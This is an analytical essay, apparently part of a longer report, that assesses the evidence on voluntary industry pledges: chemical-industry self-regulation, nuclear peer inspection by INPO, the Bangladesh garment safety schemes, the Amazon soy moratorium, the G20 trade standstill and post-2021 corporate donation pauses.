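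Later data also raise a question about the instrument. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that companies with a higher share of hazardous air pollutants were more likely to be members. A 2017 appendix by Li, Khanna and Vidovic to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* reports that such companies were less likely to be members. The relationship may have changed as companies complied with the federal rules, but the instrument is justified by a particular explanation of why companies join, and that explanation should predict whether a higher share makes joining more or less likely.

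A modest reduction in accidents is still plausible, since the matching and instrumental-variable estimates both point to one, but it may not have lasted. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and non-members. They suggest that members benefited only in the early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

The law may have contributed to any reduction in pollution and accidents. Federal safety officials introduced a new standard for hazardous chemical processes in 1992. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002, when the law also required non-members to do most of what members had promised.

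### Why safety might respond when pollution did not

An explosion destroys a company's equipment, stops production and leads to lawsuits and higher insurance bills. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the company, and the government did not regulate several of the chemicals on its register. Closer supervision may be enough to prevent accidents, but cutting pollution often means paying for new equipment or a redesigned process. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran therefore argue that members had much more to gain from keeping their safety promises than from keeping their pollution promises.

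The economists argue that companies may neglect safety even when it is in their interest, because senior managers do not always pay attention to it. An accident may be unlikely in any one year, and warnings from the factory floor may never reach head office. A chief executive who has to sign a yearly report and discuss it with rivals has a reason to ask questions. On this account, the pledge worked by drawing managers' attention to safety, and did not have to make them act against their companies' interests.

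Because the programme was a response to the Bhopal accident, plant managers may also have put its safety codes ahead of its pollution code. But the accident estimate is so uncertain that the difference between the two results could be smaller than it appears.

### Did outside auditors help?

Critics had long complained that companies were assessing their own performance. Terry Yosie, the programme's vice-president, responded to Lenox's findings in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002), saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. It had also added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association also required independent audits of the management system. Every member had to complete one by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

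Because the change to third-party certification applied only to members and took effect on a known date, Li, Khanna and Vidovic could compare how accidents changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants. Their paper, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), covered 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. A companion study of 821 plants over the same period, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), found no discernible effect on emissions.

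Serious accidents are so rare that the first study could have missed a moderate improvement. Even the larger sample in the 2014 version included only 150 accidents over 16 years, with none at members' plants in 2004 or 2009. Plants report their emissions every year, so a shortage of data is less likely to explain the emissions result.

The association refused to supply membership records despite repeated calls and emails, so Li and colleagues had to assume that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 were also members in the years between.

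The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors checked. According to Vidovic and colleagues, a company had to show that it had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress towards them. The auditors did not limit emissions or accidents, so a company with good paperwork and modest goals could pass. Companies also had less to fear from a bad audit than nuclear companies did under their industry's stricter scheme, which a federal regulator backed.

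### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports a 24% fall since 2017 in "Tier 1" events, the most serious category of accidental release, and a 26% fall in the rate of injury and illness among members' employees. It also reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004.

These figures may well reflect safer plants, but they cover only members, so regulation, better technology or changes in membership could also explain them.

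The environmental figures are even harder to interpret. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024), members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2% since 2017, while the number of plants reporting them had risen by 14%. Emissions per reporting plant had therefore fallen by about 10%, so the same data could support a claim of progress or decline. The 2025 edition showed a 6% fall in emissions since 2017. It also gave sulphur and nitrogen oxides as "emissions intensity" rather than emissions, so readers cannot compare those figures directly with the previous year's.

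### Repairing a shared reputation

Responsible Care was also meant to restore public confidence in the industry. Barnett and King used share prices to test whether it did. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they measured how the shares of other companies with chemical operations moved over the following five days, compared with how they would normally be expected to move given the overall market.

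Before Bhopal, an accident at one company cost others in the same line of business an average of about 0.3% of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the average loss was about 1.1%, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible. The company that had the accident lost about 1% on average over the whole period.

The improvement was in the effect of accidents at members' plants, which lowered other chemical companies' share prices less than before. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did. This is a problem for a voluntary scheme, because a company could get the benefit without joining or paying for any of the work.

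Barnett and King think the programme reassured investors by providing information. Members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, and the association spent millions on advertising and improved its emergency advice service. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears, although he did not expect accidents to stop.

The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it. Only about 4% of the study's 30,751 observations date from before Bhopal, and many observations are different companies' shares reacting to the same event in the same week. The early figure is therefore probably based on a handful of accidents. Memories of Bhopal may also have faded by the 1990s, but Barnett and King found that the time elapsed since the disaster had no significant effect of its own.

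Some of the reassurance may have been justified, since neighbours who know what a plant handles can prepare for a leak. But investors' confidence doesn't show that plants became cleaner. King and Lenox compare the industry with a fishing community, whose members lose their catch if they overfish. Pollution, however, damages chemical companies' shared reputation only if outsiders notice it and object. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing what people think, even if emissions stay the same.

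## What changed when pledges were given inspectors, contracts or penalties?

The outside auditors that the chemical industry brought in after 2005 checked whether a company had a management system, and companies that did badly faced few consequences. Nuclear operators in the United States, clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh and soy traders in Brazil checked the actual reactors, buildings and fields, and penalized poor performers. The nuclear and clothing schemes were conduct pledges. The soy traders made a true renunciation, but in response to a Greenpeace campaign rather than a disaster.

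### How nuclear operators judge one another

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the public lost trust in the industry. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that by the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential panel had recommended. According to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), every company authorized to run a commercial reactor has been a member since INPO was founded. The members oversee the institute but gave it the power to put pressure on any one of them.

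About every two years, a team of engineers and managers, some on loan from other plants, spends around two weeks at a site. It watches control-room crews and maintenance work, and questions staff. The team looks for excellence, not just compliance with the rules, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The plant then gets a rating from 1, the best, to 5. If managers ignore the findings, the institute can take the matter to the company's board.

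INPO keeps its reports confidential within the industry. Once a year, its president reads out the ratings at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. They have good reason to care about a badly run plant, even one owned by another company, because another meltdown could lead the government to close everybody's reactors. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this shared danger, and judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

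Insurance adds a financial penalty. A plant's rating affects its premiums, according to the CSIS slides. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces the institute's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes all operators contribute to the compensation after a serious accident at any plant. The act seems unlikely to have been the main motive in 1979, because an operator could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for one accident. Congress raised the limit to $63 million only in 1988. The industry had more pressing worries, including the 97 cancelled plants and billions in lost capital listed in Ellis (2015), *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*.

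### The regulator behind the institute

Some members challenged INPO in its first five years. The best-known test of its power came at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's nuclear station in Pennsylvania. INPO's teams criticised the station's management for several years, but the company changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both working reactors to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

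INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, and early in 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter about its management. The company's two most senior executives soon left, and the reactors restarted in 1989.

Embarrassment in front of other chief executives had therefore failed for years at the plant that most needed to improve. The NRC's order cost the company money every day the reactors stood idle, and the company could no longer ignore INPO's opinion of its management. Other operators could see that if they ignored a private warning from INPO, the NRC might close their plants.

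Bill Reilly, co-chairman of the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, saw INPO in much the same way. In 2010 he said the commission might suggest a similar body for the oil industry, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes for lessons for AI companies and found wider security gaps where either checking or punishment was weak.

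INPO and the NRC have since become close. They jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention* (2026), the country's official account of its nuclear safety. Their closeness probably helps them share what they know, but it also makes INPO less useful as an independent check on the NRC.

### Did the institute make reactors safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one.

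No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems, because one accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier risk. The industry had run reactors for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and has run them for about 4,500 since. If the risk had stayed constant at one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, we would expect nine more meltdowns, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 8,000. If the true risk was always one per 2,500 reactor-years, Three Mile Island was bad luck, and the chance of no meltdown since then is about 17% even without any improvement in safety.

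The shutdown figures are better evidence that something improved, because shutdowns were once common. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. It is hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined at the start, leaving no American non-members for comparison. After 1979 the NRC also demanded better training and emergency planning, and crews gained experience. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more to gain from keeping reactors running.

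Operators also had a financial interest in much of what INPO asked of them. Jeff Place of INPO told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. As with preventing accidents at chemical plants, the pledge may have worked partly by getting managers to attend to something already in their interest.

Peer inspection can also miss serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the corrosion before it became that severe.

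Some developers of new reactors now doubt that they need INPO. Place said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the institute had communicated little with some of them, many of which plan very small reactors. If they stay out of INPO, researchers will at last have a comparison group, though its reactors will be very different. The new companies may also care less about what the established utilities think of them.

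### Two schemes for Bangladesh's garment factories

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers, according to the London School of Economics. Large cracks had appeared in the building the day before. *Multi-stakeholder initiatives in Bangladesh after Rana Plaza* (2019) describes how managers ordered the workers back in under threat of dismissal.

Clothing brands had been sending auditors to Bangladesh for years. According to the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, nearly every mass-fatality disaster in the country's garment industry happened in a factory that the industry's auditors had inspected repeatedly. Those auditors worked for buyers who wanted low prices and quick delivery.

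Within months of the collapse, the brands formed two schemes. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh brought trade unions together with mainly European companies, such as H&M and Primark. North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, ran their own scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, as NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* explains.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
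| Who made the promises | Brands, in a contract with unions | Brands and retailers, among themselves |
| Factories covered in 2018 | About 1,600 | About 670 |
| Who inspected | Independent engineers | Independent engineers |
| Penalty for a factory that refused repairs | Loss of orders from all members | Loss of orders from all members |
| Penalty for a brand that broke its promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | No union could bring a claim |
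| Repairs reported complete in 2018 | 85% of hazards found, in spring | 93%, in December |

By 2017 the two schemes had carried out 2,334 initial inspections, according to NYU Stern (2017). They covered about 63% of the workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories. A government programme was responsible for many of the other factories, but people involved in the work complained that it was underfunded and lenient with owners who ignored it.

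The repair figures do not show that the Alliance did better. The Alliance reported several months later, and its figure covered only the factories still in the programme, so suspending a slow factory raised the average. The percentage of hazards repaired also does not show which hazards remain, since an owner can replace hundreds of unsafe wires and still have done nothing about a weak column.

### What did the contract add?

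In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) found dramatic gains in building safety and credited them largely to the Accord's binding obligations on brands. But the Alliance got a similar share of its repairs done without such a contract. Most factory owners faced the same immediate threat under both schemes, which was losing many customers at once if they refused to fix a building. According to the LSE account, both schemes also had independent inspections and robust enforcement.

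The Alliance always operated alongside the Accord, so comparing the two doesn't show how well a company-run scheme would work alone. Many factories supplied members of both schemes, and the Alliance's companies would have faced severe criticism if they had fallen far behind the Accord. Without a binding rival, a company-run scheme might have done less.

The contract mattered more for the brands. A brand saves money by buying from a cheap, dangerous factory, so it has a reason not to press the owner too hard. In 2016 the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI brought two brands to arbitration, arguing that they had failed to make suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories. The cases show that the unions could use the contract's arbitration clause, but two cases among more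 than 200 brands are little evidence of how many others behaved better for fear of a claim.

Contracts also expire, and the Alliance closed at the end of 2018, after its planned five years. The Accord continued, but pressure from factory owners and a court case led it to hand over its Bangladeshi inspections in 2020 to the RMG Sustainability Council, a local body run jointly by brands, unions and factory owners. In August 2021 brands and unions signed the International Accord, a new binding agreement lasting 26 months (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety*, 2021). They renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more, and by September 2026 it had a record 300 signatory brands (International Accord, 2026).

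At the end of August 2026, the safety programme in Bangladesh covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). Inspectors had found almost 294,000 hazards, and factories had completed 81% of their repairs on average. That is lower than in 2018, but older factories have not necessarily got worse, because new ones join with their hazards unrepaired. More troubling, the International Accord acknowledges in its *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* that hundreds of Bangladeshi factories still have not finished their repairs, more than a decade after inspections began.

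The separate agreement for Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and in September brands and unions were still preparing to negotiate its renewal. The scheme has also spread to Pakistan, but four brands, including Hugo Boss, have said they will not sign the renewed agreement there (IndustriALL, 2026), so it would not bind them.

### Checking a renunciation by satellite

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of the Amazon rainforest. By July the two associations that handled about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon had announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly cleared land there. They first made this pledge, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, for two years, then renewed it repeatedly and extended it indefinitely in 2016. The final version ruled out soy from land cleared after July 2008.

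*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies mapped the soy fields each year and compared new ones with the government's satellite record of forest clearing. The group used a public register of rural properties to identify the farms and listed those in breach. Traders had to consult the list before buying. Independent auditors also reviewed the traders' supplier lists, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*.

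The traders made the pledge, but as in Bangladesh, most of the penalty for breaking it fell on their suppliers, here farmers who had promised nothing. A farmer who cleared forest for soy risked losing access to nine-tenths of the local market, while a trader that bought the soy anyway risked mainly its reputation.

Heilmayr and colleagues estimated the moratorium's effect using a method called triple differences. After 2006, yearly forest clearing in the Amazon fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suited to soy than on other land. Soy prices or tougher policing could explain some of that gap, so the researchers made the same comparison in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savannah region the moratorium did not cover, and found a gap of 0.42 points. The difference between the two gaps, 0.56 points, is a simple estimate of the moratorium's effect. Their full model, which also adjusts for differences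 between places, gives an estimate of 0.66 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.98.

By that estimate, the moratorium reduced clearing on soy-suitable land by 35% and saved about 18,000 square kilometres of forest in ten years, plus or minus 9,000. That is a large effect for a voluntary pledge, but it explains only about a quarter of the total fall in clearing on such land since 2002. Clearing had begun to fall before the moratorium, and government action accounts for much of the rest.

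The researchers also compared places in the Amazon where the checking differed.

| Checks in place under the moratorium | Estimated change in yearly clearing |
|---|---|
| Neither monitoring nor property registration | −0.16 points, not statistically significant |
| Monitoring only | −1.14 points |
| Property registration only | −1.15 points |
| Both | −1.53 points |

The pledge had no detectable effect where nobody could connect a cleared field to a farm. Registering farms without the moratorium had no significant effect either, so identifying a farm mattered only when buyers would act on the information. This is some of the best evidence on what inspection adds to a pledge, but the monitoring was not assigned at random. The working group concentrated on municipalities that grew a lot of soy, where losing the traders' business would have hurt most even without monitoring.

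By the working group's early counts, farmers had still planted 643 square kilometres of soy in breach of the moratorium, 1.4% of all the soy in the region. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* gives 882 square kilometres for 2018. Traders often buy from middlemen as well as farmers, but only 45% of the traders wrote the moratorium's terms into their contracts with middlemen.

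### Where did the clearing go?

Farmers who could not sell soy from newly cleared Amazon land might have cleared forest somewhere else. Researchers call this leakage. It resembles substitution, except that the people who get around the pledge may not be the ones who made it.

*Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) simulated the soy market from 2011 to 2016. In the model, the moratorium saved 4,090 square kilometres of Amazon forest, but extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 53% of that gain. Clearing abroad offset only about another 3%, because American farmers met much of the lost supply by growing more soy on existing farmland.

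Heilmayr and colleagues had looked for leakage in satellite data and found no significant increase in clearing in nearby parts of the Cerrado or in unmonitored parts of the Amazon. They could not rule out effects further away. The simulation can include those distant effects, but its results depend on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices. If the simulation's leakage rate is right and also applies to the larger satellite estimate, the moratorium still prevented about 8,000 square kilometres of clearing overall.

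A scientist named Gatti told Dialogue Earth that the moratorium had encouraged people to clear land for cattle and convert it to soy later. The rules excluded soy from any pasture cleared after 2008, so converting it would have broken them. But a farmer might still clear land in the hope that the traders would one day move the cutoff date or drop the pledge.

### How Brazilian states turned the penalty around

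The traders dropped the Amazon soy moratorium. Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property, and growers had long objected that foreign buyers were punishing them for something legal. Politicians in the soy states took up the complaint and passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies whose environmental standards exceeded legal requirements. Valor International lists four states with such laws, including Mato Grosso, the country's biggest farming state.

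In April 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court said it would let Mato Grosso withdraw the incentives (Reuters, *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'*, 2025). In August the competition authority, CADE, opened proceedings against the two trade associations and 30 exporters, and ordered them to suspend the pact. A federal court soon blocked that order (Mongabay, *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now*, 2025), but in January 2026 most of the traders left the pact.

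The earlier example of two rival companies shows why a tax penalty could do this. If the penalty cuts each company's payoff for keeping the pledge from 3 to 2, the weight a company gives the next round (δ) must be at least 0.75, up from 0.5, for keeping the pledge to be worthwhile. If it cuts the payoff below 1, both companies do better by returning to the old practice, however patient they are.

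On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that both the moratorium and the state laws penalising it were constitutional. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the main traders' association welcomed the ruling but spoke of the moratorium in the past tense. CADE then closed its investigation, according to MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). Traders can therefore keep such a pledge, but some states can penalise them for it.

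Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, estimate that the moratorium's end will lead to about 14,000 square kilometres of extra clearing over ten years, give or take 6,700. The forecast assumes that the moratorium would have kept working as it did in its first decade. The Swiss branch of the conservation group WWF funded the research, and the Brazilian branch had joined the court case over the state laws.

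They also dispute that the moratorium cost farmers much. Soy farms in the Amazon have only about 600 square kilometres of forest that their owners could still legally clear, less than 1% of the area under soy, and farmers covered by the moratorium received about the same prices as nearby farmers outside it. The moratorium did have some cost, because landowners could not use about 7,400 square kilometres they had cleared legally after 2008 for soy. The end of the pact opens up that land.

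It is too early to measure the effect of the moratorium's collapse. Brazilian deforestation had already fallen to its lowest level in a decade before the traders left, and the 2026 Forest Declaration Assessment, summarised in Veja's *Amazônia em jogo* (2026), attributes much of the decline to government enforcement. Continued low deforestation could hide the effect of losing the moratorium, just as government action once made the moratorium look more effective than it was.

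Most of the traders still have their own promises to reduce deforestation, but *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* found that companies there largely kept such promises without reducing deforestation below the level expected without them. One of the researchers on the Brazilian study warned in Garattoni (2026), *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, that the trade could split, with checked soy going to Europe and unchecked soy to everyone else. In 2017 Europe bought 9% of Brazil's soy exports and China bought 82%.

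## How long did pledges last when anyone could check them but nobody could punish a breach?

Satellites checked compliance with the soy moratorium every year, and traders would stop buying from farmers who broke it. Two other pledges could be checked against public records, but nobody could punish a breach. After the financial crash of 2008, the leaders of the largest economies promised not to raise trade barriers. After a mob attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, hundreds of American companies and industry groups promised to stop or review their donations to certain politicians. Outsiders could see when each promise began to fail.

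### The G20's promise on trade

The leaders of the G20, then made up of 19 large countries and the European Union, met in Washington on 15 November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. They wanted to avoid a repeat of the 1930s, when the United States raised tariffs on thousands of imports through the Smoot-Hawley Act and other countries retaliated. According to the text in VoxEU, an economics website, they promised that for the next 12 months they would "refrain from raising new barriers to investment or to trade in goods and services". They also ruled out new export restrictions and any export support that broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

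This moratorium carried no penalty for a breach. A government could bring a WTO case against a country that broke WTO rules, but not against one that had broken only the pledge. Compliance was easier to check than to enforce. The WTO circulated its first report on new trade measures in January 2009, and in April the G20 leaders asked it to report publicly on whether they were keeping the pledge, according to the WTO (2018).

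The first breaches came quickly. World Bank economists Gamberoni and Newfarmer reported in VoxEU in March 2009 that governments, including 17 of the 20 G20 members, had introduced 47 measures restricting trade. Russia raised tariffs on used cars, and Indonesia limited imports of clothes, toys and some other goods to five ports and airports. Some measures came from outside the G20, such as Ecuador's tariff increases on more than 900 items. The economists thought the effect on trade was probably small.

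Governments also dropped some plans. In January 2009 Brazil announced licensing rules that would have covered 60% of its imports, then quickly withdrew them. President Lula said he did not want people to call the country protectionist, according to the G8/G20 Research Group's *G20 Commitment on “Rejecting Protectionism” Compliance Performance Report* (2009). Gamberoni and Newfarmer attribute the reversal to outrage from Brazilian businesses. The pledge may have made Lula more sensitive to the label, but companies that depended on imports would have objected without the pledge.

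The Research Group judged the first four months more leniently. It found that 10 of the 17 members it scored had kept the whole pledge and that the other seven had broken part of it. But it gave governments the benefit of the doubt, and it used WTO rules as its test even for the parts of the pledge that did not mention them. It also found that no member seemed to have raised restrictions on exports, but this is little evidence that the pledge had an effect, because demand was collapsing and governments wanted to export more.

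### Did members do better than countries that promised nothing?

G20 leaders repeatedly renewed the promise and added another to "roll back" the barriers they had raised during the crisis. *What Restraint?* (Evenett, 2013) assessed five years of these promises using Global Trade Alert, an independent database of government measures that affect foreign companies. By the end of August 2013, G20 members had introduced 1,527 measures that favoured domestic firms over foreign ones, and just under 89% of them were still in force.

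It is hard to tell from such a database whether breaches are becoming more common, because many come to light late. In August 2013 it contained 345 G20 measures from 2009 and 335 from 2012, but researchers had had almost four years to find the older ones. Evenett (VoxEU, 2013) therefore counted only the measures that researchers had found by August of the following year. That number rose 23%, from 273 for 2009 to 335 for 2012. The rise fits the fading-penalty example, although the euro crisis had also given governments new reasons to protect their industries.

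To test whether the pledge had any effect, Evenett compared the G20 with the next ten largest trading nations, which had made no such high-profile promise. He used six indicators, including the share of new trade policies that harmed foreigners, the share of product categories affected, and the share of harmful policies still in force. The G20 did worse on five. It did better on the sixth, the use of less transparent methods, which made up about half of its protectionist measures and nearly two-thirds of the other group's.

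Later figures from the same project, published by the World Economic Forum (2014), are consistent with the earlier ones. Countries outside the G20 sharply reduced their new protectionist measures in 2010 and 2011, while the number from G20 members kept rising.

This is poor evidence that the pledge made matters worse. Evenett did not compare the two groups before 2008, so some of the gap may have existed already. G20 governments had larger industries to rescue and more money to do it. They may also publish more of what they do, which would raise their counts in a database that relies mostly on official sources. A count also gives a duty on one kind of steel pipe the same weight as a tariff on every import. But if the pledge had strongly restrained its signatories, the effect should have appeared somewhere in these comparisons, and it did not.

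### Why tariffs stayed low

The best defence of the pledge is that the disaster G20 leaders feared did not happen. Economists Kee, Neagu and Nicita calculated an average tariff for each country, giving more weight to goods that made up more of its imports and whose sales responded more to price. They concluded in VoxEU that G20 members had generally kept their word on tariffs, though a few had raised them, including Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, Russia and Turkey. Together, higher tariffs and anti-dumping duties (extra charges on imports sold unfairly cheaply) cut world imports by at most $43 billion in 2009, or 0.4%. Imports fell by 24% that year, so the new duties account for at most about 2% of the collapse.

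The pledge is only one possible reason for this restraint. VoxEU's *Antidumping, safeguards, and protectionism during the crisis* points out that most large trading economies had already accepted legal ceilings on their tariffs in WTO negotiations, and that many were charging close to the maximum. For those countries, the pledge ruled out little that the law still allowed. Countries with legal room to raise tariffs are a better test. Some of them did raise tariffs, including Argentina, Brazil and Turkey, whose ceilings were well above the tariffs they charged, and Russia, which was not yet a WTO member, but many others held back.

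Those countries had reasons besides the pledge. Trade averaged 96% of a country's national income by the time of the crisis, up from 55% in 1970, according to Gamberoni and Newfarmer. Trade in parts had grown even faster, so a tariff was more likely to raise costs for a country's own factories. Most currencies had also fallen sharply against the dollar, which made American goods more expensive and gave local producers some protection without new barriers. IMF staff credited the public promises, trade rules and government efforts to support the economy. That seems fair, but nobody has separated the pledge's effect from the others.

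### Protection by other means

While tariffs stayed low, governments helped their own companies in ways the pledge did not clearly cover. By early 2009 they had proposed about $48 billion in subsidies for carmakers, nearly 90% of it in rich countries. A subsidy that keeps a domestic factory open can take sales from a foreign rival much as a tariff does, but a government can deny that the subsidy is a "barrier".

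Evenett, Akman and colleagues report in *Mend It, Don't End It* that G20 members had introduced 6,842 trade-distorting measures between their first summit and March 2018. Only 34% were import or export restrictions of the kind familiar from the 1930s, while more than 3,200, or nearly half, involved state aid.

| What G20 goods exporters faced in foreign markets, early 2018 | Share of their exports affected |
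|---|---|
| A tariff raised since the pledge | Just under 9% |
| Anti-dumping and similar duties | Less than 2% |
| A subsidised or bailed-out local competitor | Nearly 19% |
| Competitors eligible for state help with exports | About 75% |

These figures measure how many exports faced some distortion, not how many sales exporters lost. The last row includes tax breaks that may have changed prices very little.

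The pledge probably caused little of this apparent substitution. Governments would have rescued carmakers and banks in 2009 whatever they had said in Washington, and WTO ceilings also pushed them away from tariffs. Gamberoni and Newfarmer also noted that rich countries relied on subsidies while poorer ones used every kind of protection, and attributed the difference to rich countries' stronger finances. Still, judging the pledge by tariffs alone would have missed most of what governments were doing.

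Official monitors missed much of it. Evenett and colleagues complain that the WTO concentrated on traditional restrictions in its reports and did not revise old totals when new information appeared. The WTO also depended on governments for much of its information. In 2017 its staff stopped reporting on general economic support, typically subsidies, because many G20 governments would not cooperate, although the G20 had asked for public monitoring.

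### The end of the trade pledge

In 2016 G20 leaders extended the standstill to the end of 2018. In March 2017, two months after President Trump took office, their finance ministers met in Baden-Baden and left the usual promise to resist protectionism out of their joint statement because the United States would not accept it. In July the leaders promised to keep fighting protectionism but also recognised "legitimate trade defence instruments". They did not renew the standstill when it ran out.

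The pledge's wording lasted about ten years, although most members had breached it within four months. It is difficult to say what difference its disappearance made. According to the WTO's latest report on the G20, from late 2025, import measures introduced since the financial crisis and still in place covered 22% of G20 imports. Much of that came from 2025, when governments imposed sweeping new measures, citing national and economic security. The WTO's legal ceilings, which had helped to restrain tariffs in 2009, were still in force but did not prevent this.

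### The donation promises of January 2021

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. Hours later, 139 House Republicans and eight senators voted against accepting some of the results. Companies came under pressure to stop funding these 147 "objectors".

American companies may not give their own money to candidates for Congress, but many run a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from managers and other staff and passes them on to politicians. PACs must report their gifts to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes them, so anyone can look up whether a company's PAC has given to a particular objector. But the commission cannot punish a company for breaking a promise about whom it will support.

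*Can Stakeholders Mobilize Businesses for the Protection of Democracy?* (Li and DiSalvo 2022) uses a CNN survey of 280 large companies whose PACs had given to objectors. Of these, 87 announced a pause in all federal donations while they reviewed their policies, and another 36 said they would freeze donations only to the objectors. The remaining 157 did not reply or said they were changing nothing.

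Donations stopped almost completely at first. The largest companies and related trade groups gave objectors close to nothing in January 2021 and $28,000 in February, according to Fortune (2021). Donations are usually low in the months after an election. Over the next two years, corporate and industry PACs of all sizes gave objectors an average of about $2 million a month.

Pledges that named the objectors lasted longer than pauses on all giving. Li and DiSalvo reported in a later article that by the second quarter of 2021, companies that had paused all giving were as ready to fund objectors as companies that had promised nothing. Nearly all the companies that had named the objectors kept to their freeze through the third quarter, and as a group they remained reluctant for the rest of the year. In early 2022 significantly more of them gave to at least one objector, but they were still less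 likely to do so than other companies, and most supported far fewer objectors.

A company that ended its pause had not necessarily broken its promise, which was only to pause while it reconsidered. Even so, the comparison suggests that the pauses were a poor way to change behaviour, because any effect on companies' willingness to fund objectors had disappeared within about three months.

### Did the objectors lose money?

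Some companies stopped giving without announcing it, so comparing pledgers with non-pledgers may understate the effect of the public reaction. Meli and Gawehns found in *Guardians of Democracy?* that 70% of PACs at Fortune 500 companies gave to at least one objector in the 2021–22 election cycle, down from 82% in the 2017–18 cycle. House Republicans who had accepted the result received nearly $180,000 more from these PACs, on average, than those who had objected.

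The published version, Meli and Gawehns (2025), in *Principled Pragmatism*, compares changes over time and also finds a significant fall in donations to politicians who had supported the claim of a stolen election. Party leaders and members of important committees still received more than others. The fall reflects business's response to the attack as a whole, so only part of it would be due to the pledges.

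Li and DiSalvo forecast a smaller loss from the 36 freezes alone, about $48,000 for the average objector if the companies kept them through 2022. Objectors could make up some of this elsewhere, and in 2021 they relied more on small donors and on PACs in conservative industries such as farming.

### What employees had to do with it

The companies that froze donations to objectors differed from the others from the start. On average, 65% of their politically active employees donated to Democrats, compared with 53% at companies that paused all giving and 52% at those that made no pledge, according to an appendix by Li and DiSalvo. The companies that froze donations to objectors also averaged 171,000 employees, compared with 66,000 at those that paused all giving. Some of the later difference in donations would therefore probably have appeared whatever the companies had promised.

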